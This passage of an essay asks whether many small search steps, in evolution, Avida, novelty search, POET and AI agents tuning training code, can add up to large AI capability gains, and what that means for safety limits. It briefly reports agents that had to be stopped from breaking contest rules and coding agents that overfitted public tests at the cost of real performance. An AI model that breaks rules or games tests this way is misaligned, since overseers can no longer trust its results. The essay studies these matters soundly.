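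Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and for now the evidence fits both views. If they are right, evolution got through each stage fairly reliably once conditions allowed, and a search on a computer might skip most of the wait for those conditions. If the hard-steps model is right, small steps stall at a few points until something very unlikely happens. The origin of complex cells is especially interesting because it involved a merger, not just small mutations. Bacteria have always been the most numerous organisms, with at least 4 × 10^30 alive today, yet in about four billion years none has evolved into anything like an animal by small mutations alone.

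### Why did humans pull ahead?

Human brains are a little more than three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have the same basic layout. Spread evenly over 300,000 generations, that growth is about 0.0004% per generation, less than a tenth of the rate that Nilsson and Pelger assumed for the evolution of the eye. Yet only humans build spacecraft. At some point, small changes in the brain had very large effects on abilities.

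Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), takes human evolution as evidence about intelligence in general. Evolution didn't need vastly larger brains or vastly more time to get from an ape-like ancestor to humans. If improvements to a mind brought steeply diminishing returns, evolution should have achieved little in the last few million years, but it achieved more than in all the time before. On this reading, the landscape of possible minds has very steep parts, where a search can suddenly gain a lot with steps of the same size as before. There is no obvious reason why an AI that improves in small steps couldn't reach such a part too.

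Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that humans pulled ahead by getting around a limit specific to evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, and only their genes carry over. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. If culture passes on even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge still builds up about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Culture thus let the results of learning, a much faster search than evolution, accumulate across generations.

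A simple calculation shows how a slight improvement in brains could set this off. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The group's knowledge levels off at 2 units if the share is 50%, at 10 if it is 90%, and at 100 if it is 99%. So a species that gets a little better at teaching and copying could end up with ten times as much knowledge. If what people already know also helps them discover more, their knowledge may never level off.

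Both accounts seem partly right. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no writing, farming or science, so most of the gain since then must be cultural. But chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn to do science, so something in human brains also had to change before so much knowledge could accumulate. Mills and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to find any single mental ability that only humans have, so that change may have been modest.

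If Yudkowsky is right, small steps can produce sudden gains whenever a search reaches a steep part of the landscape, perhaps without warning. Pope's view is that sudden gains come when a small change unlocks a large amount of learning that was going to waste, and someone could look for such waste in advance. He argues that AI training has no comparable waste, because developers don't run a learning process billions of times larger than the process that shapes it and then delete the results.

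AI systems lose much of what they work out during a task unless someone saves it or trains a later model on it, so they may have a milder form of evolution's bottleneck. But removing it could hardly speed up learning as much as removing evolution's did, because developers already put so much of their computing power into training, whose results last.

Pope still thinks AI could advance very fast by other routes, for example if AI systems do a growing share of AI research, although he expects this to be less abrupt than the human case. Evolution is a poor guide to that route because our ancestors never redesigned their own brains. Pope argues that forecasts should rest mainly on evidence from AI development.

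## Must the steps along the way be rewarded?

In the model of the eye, selection favours every step, but the first step towards using citrate was harmful in many of the bacteria that might have taken it.

A *stepping stone* is a solution that can lead a search to a better one, whether or not the stepping stone itself scores well. A greedy search can use only stepping stones that improve on its current solution, so it can reach a distant goal only if simpler results along the way also raise the score.

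The number of steps between rewards can matter far more than the total number of steps to the goal. Suppose a program needs 12 particular changes to do something new, and there are always 1,000 possible changes to try. If each of the 12 improves the score on its own, someone who tries every change in turn will find them all within 12,000 tests. If only every second correct change improves the score, they have to test changes in pairs. There are about 500,000 possible pairs, so finding the six correct ones could take up to about 3 million tests.

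| Correct changes needed for each reward | Tests needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 3 million |
| 3 | 660 million |
| 12 (only the finished result scores) | 2 × 10^27 |

A greedy search that makes one change at a time can succeed only in the case in the first row. A proposer that can identify which changes belong together could skip most of the tests in the other rows.

### Evolving a logic function

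*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much intermediate rewards matter, using computer programs instead of bacteria. The software, Avida, runs populations of small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program 50 instructions long. Fifteen instructions let the program copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors occasionally replaced an instruction with another of the 26 available, or added or deleted one. A program that performed any of nine logic functions received extra processing time, so it copied itself faster. The easiest function doubled the program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The shortest program the team could write for it has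 19 instructions.

When all nine functions were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 did, even though these populations tested more versions on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million).

No particular simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues also tried 36 settings in which one or two of the simpler functions brought no reward, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every setting, and in 124 of the 360 populations. The experiment doesn't show how many more rewards the team could have removed before EQU stopped evolving.

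The successful populations took some steps that did not raise fitness. In the one the team studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, each with one or a few mutations. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The last step before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried that version. The next mutation produced EQU. When the team reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on that mutation in that program. The same was true in two other populations. A search that accepted only improvements would have rejected 66 of the 111 steps, although it might have found another route.

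In the most closely studied population, the edit that produced the EQU function changed just one instruction. EQU multiplied the program's rewards by 32, but the edit also destroyed a function that had multiplied them by 4, so rewards rose eightfold at once. EQU needed 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those were also needed for simpler functions. Nearly all the instructions EQU needed were in place before the edit. A limit on the size of edits would not have prevented this jump, and someone who tested only for EQU would have seen no progress until it happened.

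Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they biased the experiment towards evolving EQU by rewarding functions that help to build it. They answer that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good defence of Darwin, but it doesn't establish how often a difficult task comes with easier tasks that both bring rewards and supply useful parts.

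### Graded zones on an antibiotic plate

Sometimes the environment supplies the easier tasks. In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (2016), Baym, Lieberman and colleagues let bacteria spread across a plate more than a metre long, from a zone without antibiotic into zones with increasing concentrations of it. At each border the bacteria stopped until a more resistant mutant appeared, and its descendants filled the next zone. Bacteria eventually grew in the zone with the highest concentration.

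When the drug-free zone was right next to the zone with the highest dose, the bacteria failed to adapt. Partly resistant mutants appeared where some of the drug had seeped across the border, but they got no further. Adding a zone with an intermediate dose let the bacteria through, though more slowly if that dose was too high.

The intermediate zone helps because partly resistant mutants can multiply there without competition from less resistant bacteria. As their numbers grow, it becomes more likely that one of them will gain the next mutation. Baym and colleagues found highly resistant mutants trapped behind less resistant ones that had reached new ground first, so the bacteria that advanced were not always the most resistant. They had to be resistant enough to grow in the next zone and close enough to reach it.

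### When the goal is a bad guide

A search may still need such stages even if its score measures how close it is to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that such a score can be *deceptive*, keeping a search from ever reaching the goal, because stepping stones often don't resemble what they lead to. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. You have to push your fingers further in before you can get free, so a score that rewards distance between the fingers would reward the wrong move.

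*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful its score is for finding the right direction. This is plausible for goals such as human-level intelligence, where early attempts would all score close to zero, but it isn't true of every ambitious goal. For example, shortening a tour a little at a time works well for finding a short tour of a million cities.

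Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, removes the goal from the score and rewards a candidate for doing something new. It needs an *archive*, which is a store of earlier solutions, and a measure of how different two behaviours are. The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours found so far:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*),

where *μ*₁ to *μₖ* are the nearest behaviours in the archive and the current population. Candidates with high novelty become parents of the next generation, and any whose novelty exceeds a set threshold also enter the archive. The parents' offspring differ from them by small mutations. The search stops if a candidate happens to reach the goal. This is still a local search that favours high scores, but the scores change constantly, because a behaviour is worth less once the search has found others like it.

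Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot that has to drive through a maze in a fixed time. Evolution changes the small neural network that controls the robot. The goal-directed runs and the novelty runs differed only in how the robot was scored. In the goal-directed runs, a robot scored higher the closer it ended up to the goal, so one stuck in a dead end near the goal still got a good score. In the novelty runs, a robot scored higher the farther it ended up from where other robots had.

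On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs, while the goal-directed search found one in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4 of 40 runs, so selecting for closeness to the goal did not help. On the easier maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many tests. Novelty search also got a simulated two-legged robot to walk farther, averaging 4.0 metres compared with 2.9 for the goal-directed search.

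*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) confirmed the result for the hard maze, with novelty search succeeding in 48 of 50 runs. On two harder mazes, where it was allowed more than three times as many generations, it succeeded in 39 of 50 runs on one and 24 of 50 on the other.

Novelty search works well here partly because a walled maze limits where robots can end up. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than goal-directed search, which succeeded in 2 of 100. Its success also depends on which differences researchers choose to count. When they treated all robots at the same distance from the goal as identical, novelty search solved the original maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, and suggest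 using goals to refine the rough solutions it finds.

### Keeping solutions that are not the best

An archive can also help a search that selects for quality. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes an algorithm called *MAP-Elites*. The user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible combinations into cells. The archive holds the best solution found so far in each cell. At each step the algorithm picks a stored solution at random, changes it slightly and works out which cell the result belongs to. It stores the result if that cell is empty or the result is better than the solution already there.

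The program with three optional features shows why this helps. If each cell holds the best version with a given number of features on, a search that has gone from no features to A (14 points) and then AB (15 points) has filled three cells. A greedy search stops at AB. MAP-Elites also stores ABC (12 points), because ABC competes only with other versions that have three features on, and the cell for three features is empty. When it later picks ABC and switches off A, it finds BC (20 points), which replaces AB. The search gets past AB while still switching one feature at a time.

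Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary search that selected only for performance. The task was to evolve neural networks that detect patterns in both halves of a tiny image. MAP-Elites mapped the networks by how much wiring they used and how modular they were, and stored the best one found in each region of the map. Over 20 runs per method, its top networks performed better than those from the other search. Most stored networks had parents nearby on the map, but their earlier ancestors often came from distant regions. Many good networks therefore had ancestors that a search for one best network would probably have discarded. Mouret and Clune call these data preliminary.

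Archives make a search use many of its tests on solutions that nobody wants for their own sake, and they don't guarantee useful stepping stones. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) report in *Group-Evolving Agents* that in systems of self-modifying AI agents, much of the variety the search creates dies out without contributing to later progress.

### Changing the task

Both novelty search and MAP-Elites work on a fixed problem. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the problems change too. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. It starts with one untrained walker on flat ground and then repeats a cycle:

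1. It slightly alters courses that its walkers can already finish. It keeps new courses only if they are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and gives priority to unfamiliar ones.
2. It trains each walker on its own course by testing many slightly altered copies and shifting the walker towards those that do better.
3. It regularly tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

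To test whether POET's process was necessary, Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. A walker needed 230 points to succeed, but the best scores from direct training ranged from 13.6 to 39.6 across the five courses. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of a difficult obstacle, which was a local peak in score.

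The team also tried a curriculum that started on flat ground and made the course a little more like the target whenever the walker did well enough. This often worked for the easiest courses tested, but it failed on the two harder levels.

The walkers seem to have needed practice on other courses. On flat ground, for example, one walker learned to move forward in a crouch. POET put a copy on a course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. A copy of this upright walker then replaced the crouching one on the flat course and eventually scored 349 points. With the same amount of training, the crouching walker reached only 309. When Wang and colleagues switched off all transfers between courses, POET solved none of the most difficult courses.

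These comparisons favour POET in two ways. The researchers chose the target courses from those POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that it can't guarantee success on a target chosen in advance. The gradual curriculum also received only as much training as POET had spent on the chain of courses leading to the target. POET was training walkers on up to 20 courses at once, and some of that extra training may have helped produce the stepping stones. *Enhanced POET* (2020) adds that the original test was limited by its simple obstacle courses and by the lack of a general measure of open-ended progress. POET is good evidence that changing tasks can lead to abilities that direct training misses, but weak evidence that this method can produce a particular ability chosen in advance.

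Competitors can also change a task. In another study with Avida, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, complex traits arose when populations evolved in response to each other.

### Selecting for better ways to search

People designed the archives and changing tasks described so far, but selection can also improve how a population produces new variants. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) showed this in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*.

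The researchers used a bacterium with two forms, one that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of a liquid, and one that does not. Each lineage had to mutate repeatedly back and forth between the two forms. If a lineage failed to switch in time, they ended it and replaced it with a copy of a successful one. They ran four populations of eight lineages each.

In one population, which went through 80 switches, a lineage evolved a gene containing several copies of the same seven-letter sequence. When a cell copies repeated DNA, it easily adds or drops a repeat. In this lineage, those changes turned the gene off or on, which switched the bacterium's form. The mutation rate at this spot rose to about 10,000 times the original rate, while the rest of the DNA mutated no faster than before. The share of lineages that failed at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. At those rates, a lineage's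 chance of surviving ten switches in a row rises from about 5% to 35%.

Competition between individual cells can't easily explain this. A cell benefits from having the right form now, and gains no immediate advantage from being able to produce offspring of the other form. But lineages with that ability survived more often and replaced those without it. Selection among lineages therefore rewarded, over many rounds, an ability that selection among cells did not reward in any single round. The mutations were mostly small.

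This outcome was not inevitable. Two of the other populations evolved higher mutation rates throughout their DNA, and the fourth died out. The successful lineage had repeatedly faced the same two challenges, so the apparent foresight that Rainey describes in the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* is more accurately called a record of what had worked before. It could still have wider benefits, as lineages with the fast-mutating gene were also more likely to acquire other helpful mutations.

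### What a limit on step size leaves out

The 50 Avida populations that never evolved EQU tested about a billion versions in total. Their failure is encouraging for anyone who hopes that small steps will keep an AI weak. If a search accepts only immediate improvements and rewards only the finished result, it may never reach a distant goal, however long it runs.

But that limit depends on much more than the size of the steps. If developers give partial credit, keep older versions or add easier practice tasks, the search can go much further with edits of the same size. They have good reason to do this, because an AI that gets stuck early isn't very useful. A rule meant to preserve the limit would also have to restrict scoring, storage and the choice of tasks, and it would block many harmless achievements as well as dangerous ones. Withholding rewards for one suspicious skill might not be enough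 either, since EQU still evolved when any one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), who work on open-endedness, argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that any AI that surpasses people must be open-ended, and that the ingredients for building such systems already exist. Roughly, they call a system open-ended if its products keep surprising an observer (novelty) and the observer can learn from them (learnability). They argue from what superhuman AI would require, and experiments such as POET support their case only on a small scale. They also expect open-ended systems to become increasingly important for safety.

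*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that a system built to produce new things is inherently unpredictable, so people can't tell at the start whether its later products will be safe. It gives the example of discoveries that enable dangerous biological agents. Novelty alone is a poor sign of danger, since a robot that keeps stopping in new corners of a maze is also producing something new. But if later products are hard to foresee, safe early results are weak evidence that later ones will be safe, and people would have to keep inspecting new results for as long as the search runs.

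## Do small edits made by AI systems add up?

Most of the searches described so far relied on random mutation. Since 2024, people and AI systems have run similar searches on programs that train language models, but with an understanding of what they are changing. In the searches covered here, only the program improves, while the person or AI system proposing the edits stays the same.

### Thirty-one times faster in 77 records

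The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A run is finished when the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, falls to 3.28. Anyone can submit a changed training program, which sets a new record if it beats the old time. The contest is therefore a greedy search in which a whole community proposes the changes.

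METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the contest in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speedup, or an average gain of about 4.6% per record.

Later records brought much smaller gains than early ones. The first 20, up to January 2025, cut the time to about 3 minutes, a gain of roughly 14% each. The other 57 slightly more than doubled the speed, a gain of about 1.3% each.

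The record time still fell by another 20% in the three months after July 2025. It had stayed near 3 minutes until then, and at least one observer thought the contest had run out of improvements. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind this drop, each estimated to have saved 0.5 to 4 seconds. A hobbyist with about six months' experience of language models made most of them, and found testing many plausible ideas quickly more useful than working out in advance which would succeed.

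One of the 16 combined two changes. A contributor removed part of the network, which made each training step faster but the model slightly worse, and then added steps to make up some of the loss. Without the extra steps, the submission would probably have missed the target. The rules allow any number of changes per submission, so contributors can jump over a valley that would stop a search limited to one change at a time.

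METR sorted the records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known technique, together made training about 21 times faster. Speedups multiply, so the deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Ideas that contributors imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted by 3.0, and ideas they invented by 1.6.

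For example, one record came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released library that speeds up part of the network. The contributor did little more than move the program to it, and training became 30% faster. Like a bacterium that takes in a gene from another species, the program gained in one step what others had spent a long time developing.

Contributors seem to run out of existing techniques to borrow, since they invented only one of the first 20 improvements but a third of the later ones. The one invention among the first 20 was Muon, a new rule for updating the network during training, which developers have since used for much larger models such as Kimi K2. As METR points out, the list of records leaves out failed attempts, and many tricks that help a small model may not help a large one. The finished model is also no better than it was in 2024, only faster to train, so the speedup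 adds to capability only if someone uses the saved compute to train a better model.

Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to other recent records. One of the systems found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the program silently ignored a setting. These contributions were an advance on 2025, when *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al.) found that AI agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints.

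### Keep or discard

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released *autoresearch*, which lets an AI agent improve a training program on its own. The agent may edit one file, and it cannot touch the code that scores the result. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* describes the loop in Karpathy's instructions to the agent:

1. The agent changes the file and saves the new version.
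2. It trains a small model with that version for five minutes.
3. It reads the score, which reflects how well the model predicts unseen text.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and continues from there. Otherwise it goes back to the last version it kept.

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports, from Karpathy's own posts, that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the agent worked on a 12-layer network and that the changes also helped a 24-layer one. Together, the changes reduced the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

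A simple greedy rule found 20 improvements to a training program, which is more impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand. About one try in 35 succeeded, and an average success made training about 0.6% faster. The gains added up when Karpathy combined them, so this part of the landscape must be close to additive.

How much of this was research is disputed. On the forum Hacker News, one participant argued that projects like autoresearch mostly reinvent the tuning of settings. Karpathy replied that the agent can rewrite any of the code and learn from its earlier attempts, but granted that without more specific instructions it does something close to tuning. A critic answered that Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next, would have found most of the changes much faster.

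For a second round, Karpathy instructed the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, as he explained in the same Hacker News discussion. The time fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. The agent still did a lot of tuning, but it also added new parts to the network. Two that helped were the "smear" and "backout" connections, both among the 16 speedrun changes from 2025. So the agent went beyond tuning settings when Karpathy pointed it to ideas that people had already tested.

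Another participant in the discussion worried that five-minute runs favour changes that speed up early learning but lead to a worse model in the end. Any greedy rule has this weakness. But these 20 changes also worked on the larger network, which trained for much longer, and this suggests that the weakness wasn't a serious problem for them.

### Ten thousand runs for 60 steps

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, gave its agents far more computing power. In the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. One used Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They could change the update rule, the network's starting values and various settings, but not the network's design or the data.

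The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs and cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. They were good at tuning settings and combining methods but depended on people for new ideas. In one session, when they could test only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. A central part of the final record, a method called Contra-Muon, came from another contestant's public submission. The Opus agent found that submission only after Prime Intellect restarted the agent, because neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run.

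The agents also handled epistasis badly. When they tried a new update rule, they often left the learning rate (how far each update moves the network) at the value that suited the old rule. The new rule could then look worse than it was, and the agents gave up on it. They also kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had the Opus agent test removing each component and readjust some settings, its result improved by about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record. Some components had become harmful as others changed, much as the citrate mutation did in Lenski's bacteria.

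People intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing, but also to restart them, stop them breaking the rules, or move them off a method they had focused on for too long. So the 60 steps were not entirely the agents' own work.

These results were soon out of date. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested 18 newer and older models on the same task without internet access. The models started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and the best human entry by then needed 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the best human entry. It could not look up other people's submissions, although it had presumably read many relevant papers in training. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs.

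The models mostly came up with similar ideas, and the best models stood out by how they tested them. After each improvement, they checked whether the older components still helped, and they retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together. It could go through worse versions between two records because the contest's rule applied only to what it submitted.

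Better testing also made smaller gains usable. Much of the chance variation in training results comes from the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting values and other random choices. Several models found that comparing two recipes on the same seed removes most of this variation, which let them detect smaller improvements without using more compute.

### How much machinery does the search need?

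The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person supplies a starting program, instructions and a way to score results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model then "mutates" some of the better programs, while the scoring program plays the role of natural selection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve uses methods such as separate populations or MAP-Elites to preserve variety, rather than keeping only the best program.

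AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of a collection of mathematical problems and beat it on about a fifth. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also found a simple rule for assigning jobs to computers, which had been in use for over a year and frees up an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%.

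If those two figures refer to the same run, that calculation took up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%. Good local improvements often add up slowly for this reason. Large overall gains require improvements to many parts, or to the part that takes most of the time. Still, 0.7% of Google's computing capacity is a lot of computers, and one small edit can be worth a great deal if it applies to a large system.

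Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, asked how much of AlphaEvolve's machinery is necessary. Their method, published in September 2026, is almost the simplest greedy search possible:

1. Start with a program and record its score.
2. Ask a language model for 512 separate edits of the current program.
3. Run each edited program once and find the one with the highest score.
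4. If it scores at least as well as the current program, it becomes the new current program. Otherwise the current program stays.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The search stores only one program and its score, and the language model never changes. Because the search accepts a new program that ties the current score, it can drift across neutral networks, which are sets of equal-scoring programs connected by small edits.

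Beck and colleagues used fairly small, freely available language models and compared their best results with AlphaEvolve's on three mathematical problems. One is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Another, posed by Paul Erdős, is to find how small the overlap between two complementary functions can be when one slides past the other. The third is to find a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences but few distinct sums.

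| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Hill Sampling | Edits tried to reach its best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | about 7,200 |
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380923 | 0.380898 | about 36,000 |
| Sums and differences (higher is better) | 1.158 | 1.110 | about 1,000 |

Hill Sampling won on the first two problems by less than 0.01%. These results show that a greedy search can match a much more elaborate one, though the margins are too small to show that it is better. The circle result took less than five hours on eight H100 chips.

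On the third problem, Hill Sampling found its best answer in the second round and then got stuck. Beck and colleagues blame the starting program, which looked only at numbers below 250, while the best known sets are spread thinly over a range that may reach into the millions. Raising that limit is a tiny edit, but it probably doesn't help unless the program also changes how it builds the sets. In a separate run, they removed the starting program, switched to another language model, allowed more computing time and included a few sentences of advice about what good sets look like. That run reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score, up from 96%. The advice may have helped more than thousands of further edits, but the other changes make it hard to be sure.

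Beck and colleagues also tried more complex search methods on the Erdős problem, such as keeping several good programs, mixing in dissimilar ones or running separate populations. None gave a significant advantage. However, they chose this problem for these tests because it needed the fewest rounds, and variety might matter more in a longer search.

For some problems, keeping a varied pool is provably necessary. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies a search for a hidden string of *n* zeros and ones. Each candidate is one clue, such as whether a certain group of positions contains an odd number of ones, and the search can combine two clues into a new one. If it can keep only *w* clues at a time, the number of tries it needs is roughly proportional to *w* + 2^(*n* − *w*). For a string of length 100, a search that keeps 100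 clues needs on the order of 100 tries, while one that keeps 50 needs about 10^15. A search that keeps only its best candidate would take far too many tries, because no clue is much use without the others. Whether Hill Sampling is enough therefore depends on whether one program can hold all the progress made so far.

### Edits that go in circles

A language model can keep changing a program without producing anything new. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky tested this in June 2026 in *Mutation Without Variation*. They asked a model to change a short program for controlling a simulated robot, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They removed selection by accepting every valid program. They did this 150 times, with 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs.

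In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the steps led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A program's structure is its arrangement of loops, conditions and actions, ignoring details such as whether the robot turns left or right. A typical chain visited about 10 structures. When Gurkan and colleagues replaced parts of the programs at random, the chains visited about 143 structures on average, so the programming language allowed much more variety than the model produced. Some of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

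The number of structures a chain visited depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Chains visited an average of only 1.7 structures in 300 steps when the model was asked for "a small mutation", and 140 when it was asked for "exploratory modifications", about as many as with random mutation. So a developer who tells a model to take small steps may restrict its search far more than intended, or far less if the wording encourages variety. Gurkan and colleagues found it hard to predict the effect of a given wording.

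Results also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning enabled produced up to 225 structures. These tests used one chain per model and instruction, and older models than those in Prime Intellect's August runs. They also didn't measure whether the new programs were any good, which matters because random mutation produces plenty of variety, but most of it is useless for any given task.

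Models still bring back deleted code when a search uses selection, even though each improvement gives them a different program to work on and so might push them out of these circles. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 such searches of 100 rounds each, covering four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, five language models and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five rounds before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 searches.

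Only a few of the edits added up. In a typical search, the best program was six edits from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks. Most of the other edits led to dead ends. The Avida population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely took 111 steps to evolve EQU. A language model can put several coordinated changes into one edit, so it needs fewer steps, but the searches may also have stopped finding useful steps early.

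The most common type of edit was tuning numbers. Edits that changed the program's overall design, made it more efficient, or brought in an outside library were more likely to raise the score but much rarer. To see how much of the later progress was just tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from partway through the mathematical searches and tuned their numbers automatically, with only 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the best one from the entire search. In one extreme case, it scored 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full search.

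Some of the gains on the programming tasks weren't real. During a search, scores were available for public tests but not for a hidden set. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that they improved on the public tests in ways that didn't carry over to the hidden ones. In one case, steps that had each passed their test together made the program worse at the actual task, raising its public score while lowering its hidden score by the equivalent of 1,610 rating points.

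### Are these searches still local?

All these loops look like local search, because each new program is a variant of an earlier one, but limiting the length of an edit restricts a language model much less than it restricts random mutation. A 30-character line of code can take about 10^59 forms. A random search would almost certainly never find the one that loads a useful library, whereas a model trained on millions of programs might write it on the first attempt, because its training has already made most of the other forms very unlikely.

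In Hill Sampling, even a single edit can be large. The method is greedy, so it accepts an edit only if the new code scores at least as well as the old, but the language model may replace all the code it is working on. Only the model's own tendencies limit the size of each step.

Brandenberger and colleagues use a simple model to show how much an informed proposer can matter. Each solution has a score with no upper limit. Editing a solution with score *x* gives a new one with score *μx* plus random noise, so *μ* measures how much of the existing progress an edit preserves. The search can also restart at any time.

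- If *μ* is less than 1, edits tend to lose part of what the search has gained, and the best score after *n* tries grows only like √(ln *n*). Going from a thousand tries to a million raises it by about 41%.
- If *μ* is exactly 1, the best score grows in proportion to *n*.
- If *μ* is greater than 1, it grows exponentially.

A modest change in the quality of the edits can therefore turn a search that barely improves into one that improves exponentially. Real programs have limits that this model ignores, such as a training time that can't fall below zero, so exponential improvement can't last. The speedrun, with its shrinking gains, looks more like a search that is approaching such a limit or has used up the easy ideas.

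Prior knowledge makes small steps more powerful, but it also influences where they lead. The imported ideas in the speedrun, the second round of autoresearch and the failed novelty session suggest that these loops are much better at using existing ideas than at finding new ones. This limit may not make them much safer. If a dangerous capability needs only a new combination of published methods, a system that is good at combining them could reach it without inventing a new method.

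The August runs show how much the results depend on the proposer. Every model searched the same landscape, starting from the same recipe and using the same computers and rule for accepting records. After 24 hours, the best GPT-5.5 run had saved 56 steps and the best Fable 5 run had saved 280. Runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. A developer who measured how far small edits could take GPT-5.5 and treated the result as a safe limit would have underestimated Fable 5 by a factor of five.

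## Does the search speed up when it improves the searcher?

Prime Intellect's August tests showed that a better proposer makes more progress in the same time, but each model stayed the same throughout its run. In a *self-improvement loop*, an AI system changes itself or its successor and keeps the changes that score better, so each gain can make the next one easier to find. Such a loop could improve a system greatly in a short time, even if every change is small. It could also slow down, because improvements tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

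### Which grows faster, effort or difficulty?

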